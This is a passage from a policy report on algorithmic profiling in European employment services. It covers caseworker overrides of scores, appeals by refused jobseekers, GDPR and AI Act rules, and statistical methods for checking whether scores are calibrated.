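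The overrides seem to have hurt natives more than immigrants, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Natives whose caseworkers overrode at the average rate were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than if their caseworkers had never overridden. The estimated loss for immigrants was 0.9 points and not statistically significant, but because the difference between the two groups is so uncertain, the data do not show that immigrants were unaffected.

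### What German caseworkers add to a prediction

German caseworkers judge each new client's prospects without help from an algorithm, so van den Berg and colleagues could compare the caseworkers' predictions with those of a random forest and of the jobseekers themselves. In a 2023 abstract, they reported that both caseworkers' and jobseekers' predictions sometimes contain information that the model lacks. In the latest version, from 2024, they add that this is true of caseworkers only "to a lesser extent".

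The comparison favours jobseekers in two ways. Caseworkers' verdicts amounted to a yes or no, while jobseekers could give any number from 0 to 100. Jobseekers also answered four to six weeks after becoming unemployed, when some would already have had replies to applications. Most caseworkers had met the jobseeker only once, for about 50 minutes.

Caseworkers may therefore know more than they express in their verdicts. An agency that wants to use this knowledge should ask them for a probability, which it could later check against outcomes in the same way as the model's scores.

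The German and Swedish results are compatible, because a caseworker with useful knowledge may still give it too much weight, apply an eligibility rule or accept a refusal.

### Fribourg: caseworkers with a prediction on screen

In the Fribourg experiment that Arni and Körtner studied, the system showed caseworkers the predicted days of unemployment for a random half of the people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. The prediction appeared on a "barometer" whose colours marked the level of risk.

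Caseworkers shifted their effort towards people with short predicted unemployment spells, the opposite of what the canton wanted. Among people with a predicted spell of 90 days or less, showing caseworkers the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points, and by about 13 points if the caseworker had also forecast 90 days or less. Showing the prediction also raised the share who found a job within three months by 6 to 7 points. Their later earnings were no lower, so they had not simply taken worse jobs.

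However, these people did not really have better prospects. In the field, the model explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. When it predicted that one person would need 100 days longer than another to find work, the actual difference was only about 4 days on average, compared with 33 days for the same gap in the caseworkers' own forecasts. The people who got the extra meetings still found work faster, which suggests that the meetings themselves helped.

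Arni and Körtner's explanation, fear of blame, fits the way Switzerland monitors its employment offices. An office's rating depends mainly on how quickly people return to work, and most supervisors check the ratings at least once a month. In a simple version of the researchers' mathematical model, the prediction serves as the supervisor's benchmark, and the caseworker avoids blame by shortening the expected spell by at least

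1 − (κ × p) / b

where p is the predicted number of days, b is the number the caseworker expects without extra effort, and κ is how much leeway the supervisor allows.

Suppose the supervisor allows the predicted time (κ = 1) and the caseworker expects a spell of 120 days. If the prediction is 115 days, shortening the spell by 4% is enough to avoid blame. If the prediction is 90 days, the caseworker has to shorten the spell by 25%, which may take a few extra meetings. But if the caseworker expects 300 days and the prediction is 90, they would have to shorten it by 70%, which is probably impossible, so extra effort would do little to prevent blame. This would explain why the effect was largest when both forecasts were short.

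The effect on meetings should be read with some caution, because Arni and Körtner also tested three other kinds of caseworker behaviour (sanctions, places on programmes and the number of applications required) and found no clear change in them. The effect was also weaker in some analyses that did not divide predictions into three groups.

Caseworkers also disliked the system. Most refused to fill in the questionnaire that the model needed until supervisors made it almost compulsory. In an older Swiss trial, some caseworkers received a statistical tool for choosing programmes but rarely followed it, and Rambjer reports that employment did not differ significantly between the groups.

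### Why an override rate says little about oversight

Override rates vary widely from place to place. In Catalonia, caseworkers changed about 20% of the group assignments made by the rules. In Poland, which sorted jobseekers into three profiles from 2014 to 2019, they changed about 0.6%, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Polish clerks said that they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed that the computer was objective. In Portugal, counsellors use a predicted risk of long-term unemployment to help choose support, so they can ignore the prediction without formally changing it, and an override rate would not include those cases.

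The Polish figure looks like rubber-stamping, and the reasons clerks gave support that reading. But a low override rate can also be right. Suppose a model is well calibrated and, as in the earlier example, interviews give caseworkers reason to reverse about half of the decisions near the threshold and none of those far from it. If 20% of an agency's jobseekers have scores near the threshold, good caseworkers should override about 10% of all recommendations. If only 4% do, the right rate is about 2%.

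A high override rate is just as ambiguous. A caseworker who tossed a coin for everyone near the threshold would also override 10% of recommendations in the first agency, without improving decisions on average. In Catalonia, Junquera and Kern found that statistical models ranked people much better than the rules in use, so an override rate of 20% might be too low there. The high rates in Sweden partly reflect eligibility rules and a model that underestimated people's chances of finding work.

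Override rates also depend on procedure. Caseworkers will give up on some good overrides if a committee has to approve them, and will accept some bad recommendations if doing so takes no thought. Sweden dropped its committee in April 2023, so a higher override rate since then would not show that caseworkers had become more careful. It would be more useful to know what happened to jobseekers in cases where the committee would have blocked an override.

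Whether the algorithm was overridden for a Swedish jobseeker depended partly on which caseworker was free at the time of the meeting. Jobseekers were matched with caseworkers at random, yet some caseworkers left 71% of people to search alone and others 97%. Chance explains only some of that spread. When one caseworker's override rate with other clients was 10 percentage points higher than a colleague's, a new client's chance of being overridden was about 4 points higher.

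An agency can check whether caseworkers' overrides pick out people with good job prospects by comparing outcomes among people with similar scores who get no support. Those whose caseworker overrode a recommendation of support should find work more often than those for whom the algorithm recommended none. If they do not, the overrides are probably not picking out people with good prospects. The agency should leave out overrides that only apply an eligibility rule.

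### A label, a probability or a range

Experiments outside employment services give some idea of how caseworkers would respond to more information about a prediction. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to guess, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw only the model's answer, and others also saw its confidence. Those who saw the confidence relied on the model more when it was high and less when it was low, as an agency would want caseworkers to do with predictions of 0.85 and 0.47. But their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people knew too little themselves to correct the model's mistakes. Caseworkers might do better because they have met the jobseeker.

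Professionals can combine their own knowledge badly with a prediction. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists a model's probabilities for various diagnoses. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, although both were based on the same X-ray. A caseworker makes the same mistake of double counting by adjusting a prediction for a jobseeker's age when the model has already used it.

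A 2025 experiment by Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky found similar behaviour among people checking whether statements were true. They put in less effort when the model was confident, and they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best arrangement automated the decision when the model was confident and passed uncertain cases to people, who saw the full prediction. Nearly all of the gain came from the automation rather than from showing people the prediction.

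Showing caseworkers a range instead of a single number could backfire. When Sean McGrath and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment rents, those who saw the uncertainty around a model's prediction gave estimates closer to the prediction than those who saw a single number. This happened whether the uncertainty was large or small. If caseworkers react the same way, showing "0.39 to 0.55" instead of "0.47" could make them less willing to override, even though the range extends well below the threshold of 0.45.

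Calibration also matters more when caseworkers see the probability. In experiments published in 2024, Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people made worse decisions when a model was overconfident or underconfident, and that they rarely noticed the miscalibration. Telling them about it did not help, because they then relied on the model too little. An agency should therefore recalibrate its scores before showing them, rather than just warn caseworkers that the scores are miscalibrated.

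A displayed score can also affect a caseworker's confidence. In a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, people who worked with a confident model became more confident in their own judgement, and the effect persisted after the model was taken away. Asking caseworkers for their own forecast first, as Fribourg did, at least records what they thought before they saw the model's forecast.

In a field trial with Portuguese employment counsellors, Leid Zejnilović and colleagues found that explaining a model's predictions made counsellors slightly more confident in their decisions but barely affected the quality of those decisions.

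Algorithmic support can work well in public services. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly gave child protection workers access to an algorithm when they decided which reports to investigate. Stockholm University's *New Working Paper* reports that access reduced maltreatment-related hospital admissions, especially among disadvantaged groups, as well as the surveillance of Black children. The trial tested the effect of having the tool, so it does not show how best to present a risk.

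Most of the display experiments used online volunteers who made quick guesses about strangers. They had no supervisor and no client in front of them, and their decisions could not change the right answer. The Fribourg result suggests that the supervisor matters a great deal. Arni and Körtner contrast it with Alex Albright's research on bail, where judges followed recommendations partly because doing so protected them from blame if a defendant reoffended. A label such as "no support" may protect a caseworker in the same way. But a supervisor can hold a predicted number of days against the caseworker if the jobseeker takes longer to find work.

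An employment probability probably falls somewhere in between. If a caseworker refuses support and the person finds no work, a prediction of 0.85 is a good excuse. A prediction of 0.47 is a weaker one, so the caseworker may prefer to override the algorithm. That would move caseworkers' attention towards cases near the threshold, where it is most useful, but it would also encourage them to support anyone whose failure to find work might look bad.

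Sweden could test this with little setup, since its booking system already assigns caseworkers almost at random. The agency could show one group of caseworkers only the category, a second group the score's distance from the threshold, and a third group that distance with a range around it. With about 2,200 jobseekers near the threshold in each group, the difference in override rates between two groups would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Finding out whether the overrides were any better would take many more people and at least six months of waiting.

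## What a jobseeker can contest on appeal

A jobseeker who thinks a refusal is wrong can ask the agency to review it or, where national law allows, take it to court. In the running example, the jobseekers at 0.47 and 0.85 received the same refusal, but they would need very different evidence to overturn it.

| Ground of appeal | Evidence needed | Refused at 0.47 | Refused at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
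| A wrong input | Proof of the right value, and a new run of the model | Wins if the correction lowers z by more than 0.08 | Wins only if it lowers z by more than 1.93 |
| A missing fact | Proof of the fact, and a reason to think it is rarer among people who find work | Needs a likelihood ratio below 0.92 | Needs a ratio below 0.14 |
| Poor calibration for people like the appellant | Outcomes of many similar people who got no support | Matters if the score is more than 2 points too high | Matters if it is more than 40 points too high |
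| The threshold | Agency documents on which threshold applied and why | Matters if it should have been above 0.47 | Matters if it should have been above 0.85 |
| Discretion the caseworker failed to use | Case notes and internal instructions | A proper interview could easily change the result | A proper interview rarely would |

(Here z is the total that a logistic regression converts into a probability.)

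### Wrong inputs and missing facts

A wrong input is the easiest ground to prove because the appellant needs no statistics. A certificate or an old contract shows the right value, and the agency can rerun the model with it. Article 16 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

For a jobseeker with a predicted probability of 0.47, a correction of 0.08 is enough to change the result. The deduction for women in Austria's illustrative model was larger than that, at 0.14. At 0.85, changing the result would take three errors, each as large as the effect of an unrecorded health impairment in the Austrian model for young adults.

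The hard part of an appeal is finding the error in the data. For almost five months in 2020, the Swedish tool read the wrong country of birth or disability status for some jobseekers, who had no way to notice. An appellant should therefore start by asking for the value of every input and the date of the profiling.

A jobseeker with a predicted probability of 0.85 can still win an appeal if the model is missing a strong enough fact. Suppose an electrician's licence has lapsed and the next exam is five months away. If 1% of the people who find work within six months have an obstacle like this, compared with 8% of those who don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.125 and the probability falls from 0.85 to 0.41. Nobody will have figures this exact for an appeal, but the electrician can show that they cannot work in the trade for most of the six months and that the model has no data on licences.

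At a predicted probability of 0.47, a much weaker fact is enough to win the appeal, but the appeal is also easier to dispute. A long commute might have a ratio of 0.90, which would reverse the refusal, or 0.95, which would not, and nobody can tell which from a single case.

### Why the outcome proves little

A jobseeker with a predicted employment probability of 0.85 who finds no work after searching for six months might appeal on the ground that the model was obviously wrong. This argument is weak because a single outcome cannot contradict a probability between 0 and 1. If the model is calibrated, 15 of every 100 people with this score find no work, and the appellant may be one of them.

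Failing to find work within six months is still some evidence that the score was wrong. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the appellant's true probability was 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.85. Finding no work is four times as likely at 0.40 (60% against 15%), so the chance that the score was wrong rises from 10% to 31%. The same outcome is very weak evidence if the prediction was 0.47 and the alternative is 0.42, because it raises a 10% chance of error only to 11%. If the person does find a job, that doesn't prove the agency was right either.

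A challenge to calibration has to be based on the outcomes of everyone with similar scores and a relevant shared trait, such as being over 50, whether or not they appealed. Twenty unemployed appellants are no better as evidence than one, because people who found work have little reason to appeal.

A claim that the score is too high for people like the appellant is easiest to prove when the score is far above the threshold, where correcting it is least likely to change the decision. If only 70 of 100 similar people with a score of 0.85 found work, the shortfall is about four standard errors, so the score is almost certainly too high. But 0.70 is still far above the 0.45 threshold, so the appellant would still be refused the course. For an appellant with a score of 0.47, a true rate of 0.42 would change the decision, but putting that rate two standard errors below the threshold takes data on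 about 1,100 similar people, which an individual can rarely obtain. If the challenge succeeds, the right remedy is to recalibrate the scores for the whole group.

Six months of unemployment may still help in a simpler way, because the jobseeker can cite it as a new fact and ask for a new assessment instead of contesting the old one.

### The threshold and the caseworker

An agency can apply the wrong threshold. The Swedish thresholds depended on the date and on how long the person had been unemployed, so a wrong registration date could change the recommendation. The error is as easy to prove as any other wrong input, but it matters only if the score lies between the correct threshold and the one the agency applied.

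Jobseekers will find it harder to argue that a correctly applied threshold was badly chosen. An appellant could point out that AMS gave two different accounts of how it chose its limits, or that Sweden set its thresholds partly to meet enrolment targets. But an agency with too few places has to turn some people away, and a court may well accept a limited budget as a reason for the threshold. Moving the threshold to 0.48 would help only the first jobseeker. If a court found that the agency had no legal authority to use the threshold, both jobseekers could ask for a new decision.

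A caseworker must consider the individual case whatever the score, and a jobseeker can appeal on the ground that this did not happen. Useful evidence includes case notes that ignore a document the jobseeker handed in, or an instruction to follow the recommendation. The usual remedy is a fresh decision, which is more likely to change the outcome when the score is near the threshold. With the interview described earlier, a new interview would reverse about half of refusals at a score of 0.47 and none at 0.85.

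### What the Swedish letters leave out

To use any of these grounds, a jobseeker has to know how the agency reached its decision. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analysed the letters the Swedish agency sent about Prepare and Match before April 2023. A typical letter said that the agency had compared the person's information with statistics to judge how near they were to the job market. It then named the four factors that had contributed most, such as unemployment history and city of residence. People who were refused got a written statement only if they asked for one.

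The letters named the factors but did not give their values, the score or the threshold. A jobseeker could learn that their unemployment history had mattered, but not what the agency thought that history was or whether it had raised or lowered the score.

Software filled in a template, and caseworkers were told in training slides not to edit the text. The length of unemployment always came first, even when it had little effect. A method called LIME ranked the other factors by building a simpler model that approximates the neural network for similar cases. LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction, so the ranking was unreliable as well as vague.

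The list could also present a factor as supporting the finding when it had counted against it. Take a 50-year-old whom the agency had classed as "too near" to the job market after two weeks of unemployment. Even if age had lowered the person's estimated chance of work, the letter would still have listed it as a reason for that finding.

The study contrasts this with a model letter from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about reducing someone's disability compensation. The letter gives the rule (work capacity must be reduced by at least half), the fact (24 hours of work a week for more than three months) and the conclusion. The recipient can dispute the hours or the conclusion drawn from them.

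Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) investigates complaints about public authorities. JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får allvarligt kritik* (2026) explains that under Swedish law, a decision that significantly affects someone must normally state the rules applied and the circumstances that decided the matter. If a threshold decided the matter, a letter that omits it arguably does not meet this requirement.

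JO was dealing with a different programme, from which the agency had removed a man in April 2025. The agency's decision systems limit reasons to between 400 and 2,000 characters. The reasons for his removal did not fit in the decision form, so the form said "sent separately". The post returned the letter, and he learned of the decision only in May. JO called it completely unacceptable for software to stop the agency from meeting its legal duties. In a second decision on the same day, JO (2026) examined the agency's practice of keeping two versions of some decisions, one for the person and one for internal use, so an appellant should ask whether a second version exists.

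*Too Far Away from the Job Market* proposes better wording. The simplest version explains that a statistical tool estimates the person's need for support, that the agency's "current enrolment criteria" divide people into three categories, and which category the person is in. It ends with a statement that the caseworker agrees, which the template should include only if the caseworker does.

A second version would add numbers, telling the jobseeker, for example, that their need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the greatest need, and that the agency currently recommends Prepare and Match for scores from 3 to 7. These two statements would fit within even the 400-character limit. The study proposed them on condition that the model itself accounted for length of unemployment, which the 2023 version does.

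The study converts a probability p to this scale as 10 × (1 − p), and support starts above 5.5. The jobseeker at 0.47 would have a need of 5.3 and the one at 0.85 a need of 1.5. Rounding to whole numbers would hide information that an appellant needs, because everyone between 0.45 and 0.55 would get a 5. Almost any new fact could reverse the refusal near 0.45, but it would take a fairly strong one near 0.55.

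### Should the agency disclose the score and the margin?

The margin is the distance between a jobseeker's score and the threshold. Knowing it would help jobseekers decide whether an appeal is worthwhile. The jobseeker at 0.47 would learn that correcting one input might change the result, while the one at 0.85 would learn that only a drastic correction could.

One objection to disclosing the margin, meaning how far a jobseeker is from the threshold, is that jobseekers could game the system. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* includes a sample explanation in which looking for part-time work adds two points to a person's need for support. Anyone slightly short of the threshold would know what to say at the next meeting. The paper also proposes letting jobseekers ask the system "what if" questions, which would make gaming easier. The risk depends on the inputs, because an agency can check age,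 education and past unemployment, but not how many hours someone really wants to work. In the Danish model, a single answer about confidence could decide the result. To limit gaming, an agency could disclose the margin only after the decision, and ask for proof when a changed answer would reverse it.

Discouragement is a more serious worry for people with low probabilities. Someone who reads that they have a 0.15 chance of finding work may search less. But the Swedish agency already tells such people that they are "far away from the job market", which is also discouraging and gives them nothing they can check. Seeing the number might help someone at 0.47, because "near to the job market" could lead them to expect a job when they are more likely not to find one within six months.

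A score of 0.47 against a threshold of 0.45 also looks more exact than it is. The agency should state in the letter roughly how large the error is, and should not publish scores it has never checked for calibration.

On balance, jobseekers who are refused should get the score, the threshold and the values of the inputs. The inputs matter most, because anyone can check them without understanding probabilities. They are also the least controversial to disclose, because they are the jobseeker's own data.

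### The legal rules as of December 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions. For example, national law can authorise such decisions if it also protects the people concerned.

On December 7, 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for agencies to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having staff sign decisions. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, while lenders decided whether to give them loans. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A caseworker's signature is therefore not enough to avoid Article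 22 if the score largely determines what the caseworker does.

If Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, the court explained what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer was entitled to an explanation of how the check had actually used their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. If a company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

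Giving a jobseeker that kind of explanation would come close to disclosing the margin between their score and the cutoff. For a score of 0.47, an honest explanation would be that almost any unfavourable correction would have changed the result.

On June 11, 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, limited this right in the case of a man who wanted to know the logic behind his credit score. A lower court had ruled in his favour because companies could use the score to refuse him credit. The supreme court annulled that judgment because nobody had established that a specific automated decision had affected him. A jobseeker who has received a refusal can meet this requirement more easily, but still has to show that the score largely determined the refusal.

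The EU's AI Act adds two rules for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services. Support from an employment service is probably one of these services. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions that a person really made with the system's help.

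As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including Article 14, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 directly, but it would delay the rules Article 86 depends on to determine which systems are high-risk. An appellant should check which version of the Act was in force on the date of the decision. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2, 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless their design changes significantly. That later deadline could apply to Sweden's 2023 model, so the GDPR is the safer basis for an appeal.

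### How the Austrian case ended

AMS and Austria's data protection authority argued for five years over whether AMS advisers or the algorithm made the decisions. The authority banned the system in August 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) overturned that judgment, and the Federal Administrative Court had to examine the case again.

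The authority accepted that AMS's internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision. It argued that the guidelines did not bind AMS, so nobody could check whether AMS followed them. It also argued, citing expert reports, that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation.

On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS. According to PPC Land, the court found that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first. They were trained to look for things the system did not record, such as debts, housing problems, motivation and detailed qualifications, and were allowed or even obliged to depart from its result when their own assessment differed. If a jobseeker disagreed with the assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement and explain the reasoning. Each office had an ombudsman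 for complaints and monitored how often advisers changed the result, so it could step in if an adviser accepted every result.

These safeguards are sensible, and most would also help a jobseeker prepare an appeal. But according to PPC Land, the ruling relies on guidelines and controls, not on figures for how often advisers disagreed with the system. The court saw "no indications" that advisers would treat the result as decisive, though AMS had run only a voluntary pilot, so there was little experience from which to draw any. Caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg did the opposite of what the canton wanted once they saw predictions, so instructions are weak evidence of what staff will do.

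The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. Eurofound notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary one, but there is no public sign that it did. VOL.AT describes the annulment of the ban as final. Neither side has much reason to continue the case now that the system is gone.

### The Swedish inquiry

Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, announced an inquiry into the Prepare and Match tool on November 5, 2026, after tips from the public and media reports. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), the inquiry covers whether the system is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions, and whether jobseekers know how the employment agency uses their data. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that jobseekers were not told about the profiling, that caseworkers did not understand the tool, and that lawyers at the agency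 had resigned in protest.

IMY scheduled a full-day inspection by six of its staff for November 24. Wallenrud (2026) reports in *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* that the agency would have to demonstrate the live system and that IMY would interview caseworkers online in the following weeks. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027.

The interviews may be the most useful part, because managers can describe the rules but caseworkers know whether they have time to question a recommendation. IMY also has some influence in practice. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the Social Insurance Agency suspended a model that flagged benefit fraud after IMY intervened.

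### Is a power that caseworkers seldom use enough?

The Austrian and Swedish cases both raise the question of whether a formal power to override satisfies the law if caseworkers hardly ever use it.

There is a good argument that human review can satisfy the law even when caseworkers rarely override the model. The law protects people from decisions that nobody considered, and a caseworker who interviews someone, weighs the evidence and agrees with the model has considered the case. If few jobseekers are near the threshold, a careful caseworker will rarely have reason to override a good model. If a court demanded a minimum override rate, it would encourage agencies to override the model just to meet it, and some jobseekers would lose support as a result.

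The opposing argument starts from the SCHUFA test, which depends on what actually guides the decision. If the result follows the score in nearly every case, the score guides the decision, regardless of the guidelines. The power to override the score also means little if using it is risky or slow. Polish clerks cited both risk and delay as reasons for almost never changing a profile.

The second argument is stronger when an agency can produce only the guidelines. If the override rate is low, the agency should have to show that caseworkers had the time, information and authority to disagree, though a low rate alone should not settle the matter. The best cases to examine are those near the threshold. If caseworkers never depart from the recommendation in these cases, even when a jobseeker brings new evidence, they are probably not making the decisions themselves.

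A court should also look at the decision under appeal, not the agency's average override rate. Swedish caseworkers overrode the algorithm often enough in 2022 to suggest real discretion. But they needed a committee's approval to place someone in Job Search Assistance against the recommendation, and Rambjer's data include no such placement. If a jobseeker wanted that programme but their score did not lead to a recommendation for it, the algorithm had in effect made the decision. The committee no longer exists, so IMY will need newer figures to judge the current system.

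## How to check calibration without access to the model

A journalist, a researcher or a group of jobseekers can test whether an agency's scores are calibrated without seeing the model. They need only the scores it gave people and a record of who found work. If the scores are calibrated, 47% of the people with a score of 0.47 should find work, whether a neural network or a clerk using a points sheet produced the score.

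Checking calibration requires data on outcomes, even with full access to the model. Kayser-Bril reported that AMS released only two of its 96 models despite promising transparency. With all 96, anyone could have calculated a score for an invented jobseeker, but not checked whether real people with that score find work as often as predicted. A one-page table of scores and outcomes would have been more useful for this purpose.

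### The COMPAS precedent

The best-known outside test of this kind was of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched more than 7,000 of those people with their later criminal records. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

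Both sides based their arguments on the same scores and outcomes, and neither needed the formula. Both could be right, because a calibrated score generally produces different error rates in groups with different base rates.

A COMPAS score of 7 is a rank, not a probability, so the data could show whether a 7 meant the same for Black and white defendants, but not whether it was too high for both. Some employment models have the same limitation. *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from an EU-funded project, reports that the developers of the Irish model found in 2014 that its score measured relative disadvantage and was unlikely to predict the probability of long-term unemployment. An outsider should therefore first find out what the agency says its score means.

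### Four levels of data

| Data | What an outsider can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's score and outcome | Errors at any score and, with enough people, in any group | Why the errors occur |
| Each person's category and outcome | Whether the success rate falls outside the category's limits | Errors within those limits |
| Totals, such as the average score and the share who found work | Whether scores are too high or too low on average | Errors that cancel out |
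| Outcomes only | Whether the job-finding rate has changed since the training period | Whether any prediction was right |

Outcomes alone can suggest that a model is miscalibrated. If the share of jobseekers who find work has dropped by ten percentage points since the agency last calibrated its model, the scores are probably too high.

Combining totals from different publications can sometimes provide a check on calibration. For example, if scores alone determined VDAB's three groups, the sizes of the groups in August 2026 would put the average score between about 0.18 and 0.50, and a job-finding rate outside that range would show that the model was miscalibrated. But VDAB also uses other criteria, and the range is so wide that most badly calibrated models would pass.

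### Ways to get the data

The easiest way to check calibration is to ask the agency for a table with one row for each narrow range of scores. Each row should give the number of people, the sum of their scores and the number who met the model's definition of success. The table should cover a single version of the model and separate people who got support from those who did not. It would contain no personal data, so the agency has less reason to refuse, though it may leave out very small counts. Sweden has long had a public right to official records, and Austria introduced a general right to information in September 2025.

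How much a request for information reveals about calibration depends on its wording. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes how a member of parliament, the equal treatment ombud and the digital rights group epicenter.works all got answers about the AMS system in 2018 and 2019. The ombud asked 20 questions. Epicenter.works asked eight, on topics including data, parameters, costs and the possibility of an audit. A question about employment outcomes at each score would have revealed more about calibration than most of these.

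Agencies may already have the numbers needed to check calibration. Since January 2025, Arbetsförmedlingen has published ratings of one to four stars for the private companies that help Swedish jobseekers. To calculate them, it predicts each participant's chance of getting a job or starting a course, using a model similar to its profiling tool. It presumably then compares these predictions with what happened, so it should be able to release the expected and actual totals. The stars alone can't be used to check calibration, because they would not change much if the model overestimated the chances of every company's participants equally.

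Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles jobseekers to a copy of the personal data an agency holds about them, normally within a month. They could pool the replies and add whether they found work. In 2018, more than 2,000 people donated their SCHUFA credit reports to a similar project organised by the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany.

Researchers can get much better data if an agency cooperates. Rambjer had every profiling assessment the Swedish agency made from early 2020 to December 2022, linked to monthly payroll records. The Catalan service gave Junquera and Kern records for a random sample of 25,000 people from each of four years. Random sampling avoids the problem that volunteers may be unusual. But such access can take a long time to arrange, and researchers usually can't share the records.

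Auditors and regulators can require an agency to hand over data. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand any information it needs for its work, so IMY could ask for a table of scores and outcomes as part of its current inquiry in Sweden. Data collected by an oversight body can also reach the public. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet tested the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's fraud model using records on more than 6,000 people, obtained from the inspectorate that oversees the agency.

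### Testing scores against outcomes

The 400 invented jobseekers can show how the tests work. There were 100 people at each of four scores, and an outsider would begin by drawing a calibration curve with a confidence interval around each point. For an observed share o among n people, the 95% interval is approximately

o ± 1.96 × √(o(1 − o)/n)

| Score | Observed share | 95% interval | Includes the score? |
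|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.32 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.54 | Yes |
| 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.52 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.81 | No |

Each of the four intervals can give a false alarm, so the analyst can widen them from 1.96 to 2.5 standard errors to keep the total risk at about 5%. The interval for the score of 0.15 then runs from 0.13 to 0.35, which includes the score, but the score of 0.85 is still outside its interval. In real data few people share the same score, so the analyst has to group similar scores or fit a curve. Timo Dimitriadis and colleagues published a method in 2023 that puts a confidence band around the whole curve at once. It assumes only that the true chance of the outcome never falls as the score rises.

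Logistic recalibration can test a model's calibration as well as correct it. A calibrated model should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For the 400 jobseekers, the intercept is −0.08 with a standard error of 0.11, which is consistent with 0. The slope is 0.58 with a standard error of 0.09, almost five standard errors below 1.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 that needs no bins or fitted curve. It checks whether the Brier score is higher or lower than it should be if every score is right:

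z = Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)(1 − 2sᵢ) / √( Σ (1 − 2sᵢ)² sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) )

For a calibrated model, z is between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The predictions for the 400 jobseekers have a Brier score of 0.2274, compared with the 0.1829 expected if they were calibrated, and z is 17.8/3.83 = 4.7. The test clearly rejects the hypothesis that the predictions are calibrated, although the observed-to-expected ratio is exactly 1.

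Spiegelhalter's test has a serious weakness for an agency with a threshold of 0.45, because it multiplies each error by (1 − 2s), which is close to zero when the score s is near 0.5. An error at 0.47 therefore counts for less than a tenth as much as an equal error at 0.15 or 0.85. The test can also miss scores that are too high everywhere. If 20 of 100 people with a score of 0.30 find work, and 60 of 100 with a score of 0.70, every score is ten percentage points too high, but the errors cancel and z is 0. The observed-to-expected ratio shows the problem, because 80 people found work and the scores predicted 100. An outsider should therefore calculate both z and the ratio, and test the scores near the threshold separately.

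### How many people a test needs

If a model gives a score of s and the true rate is r, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the error in a two-sided test at the 5% level is

n = [ (1.96 × √(s(1 − s)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))) / (s − r) ]²

For a 90% chance, 0.84 becomes 1.28. The table shows the results for a score of 0.47 that is too high.

| Size of error | People needed for 80% chance | People needed for 90% chance |
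|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,040 |
| 10 points | 190 | 260 |

To detect a five-point error at a score of 0.47, an outsider would need outcomes for about 780 people with scores close to it. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, only 4% of people would score between 0.45 and 0.49, so the outsider would need about 19,500 outcomes in total. The 11,082 spells in the Catalan restricted test set would include about 440 in that range. A pooled request with 2,000 replies would include about 80, enough to detect an error of about 15 points.

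Comparing calibration between groups requires more data. To show that scores near 0.47 are off by five percentage points more for one group than for another, an evaluator needs about 1,550 people from each group with scores in that narrow range.

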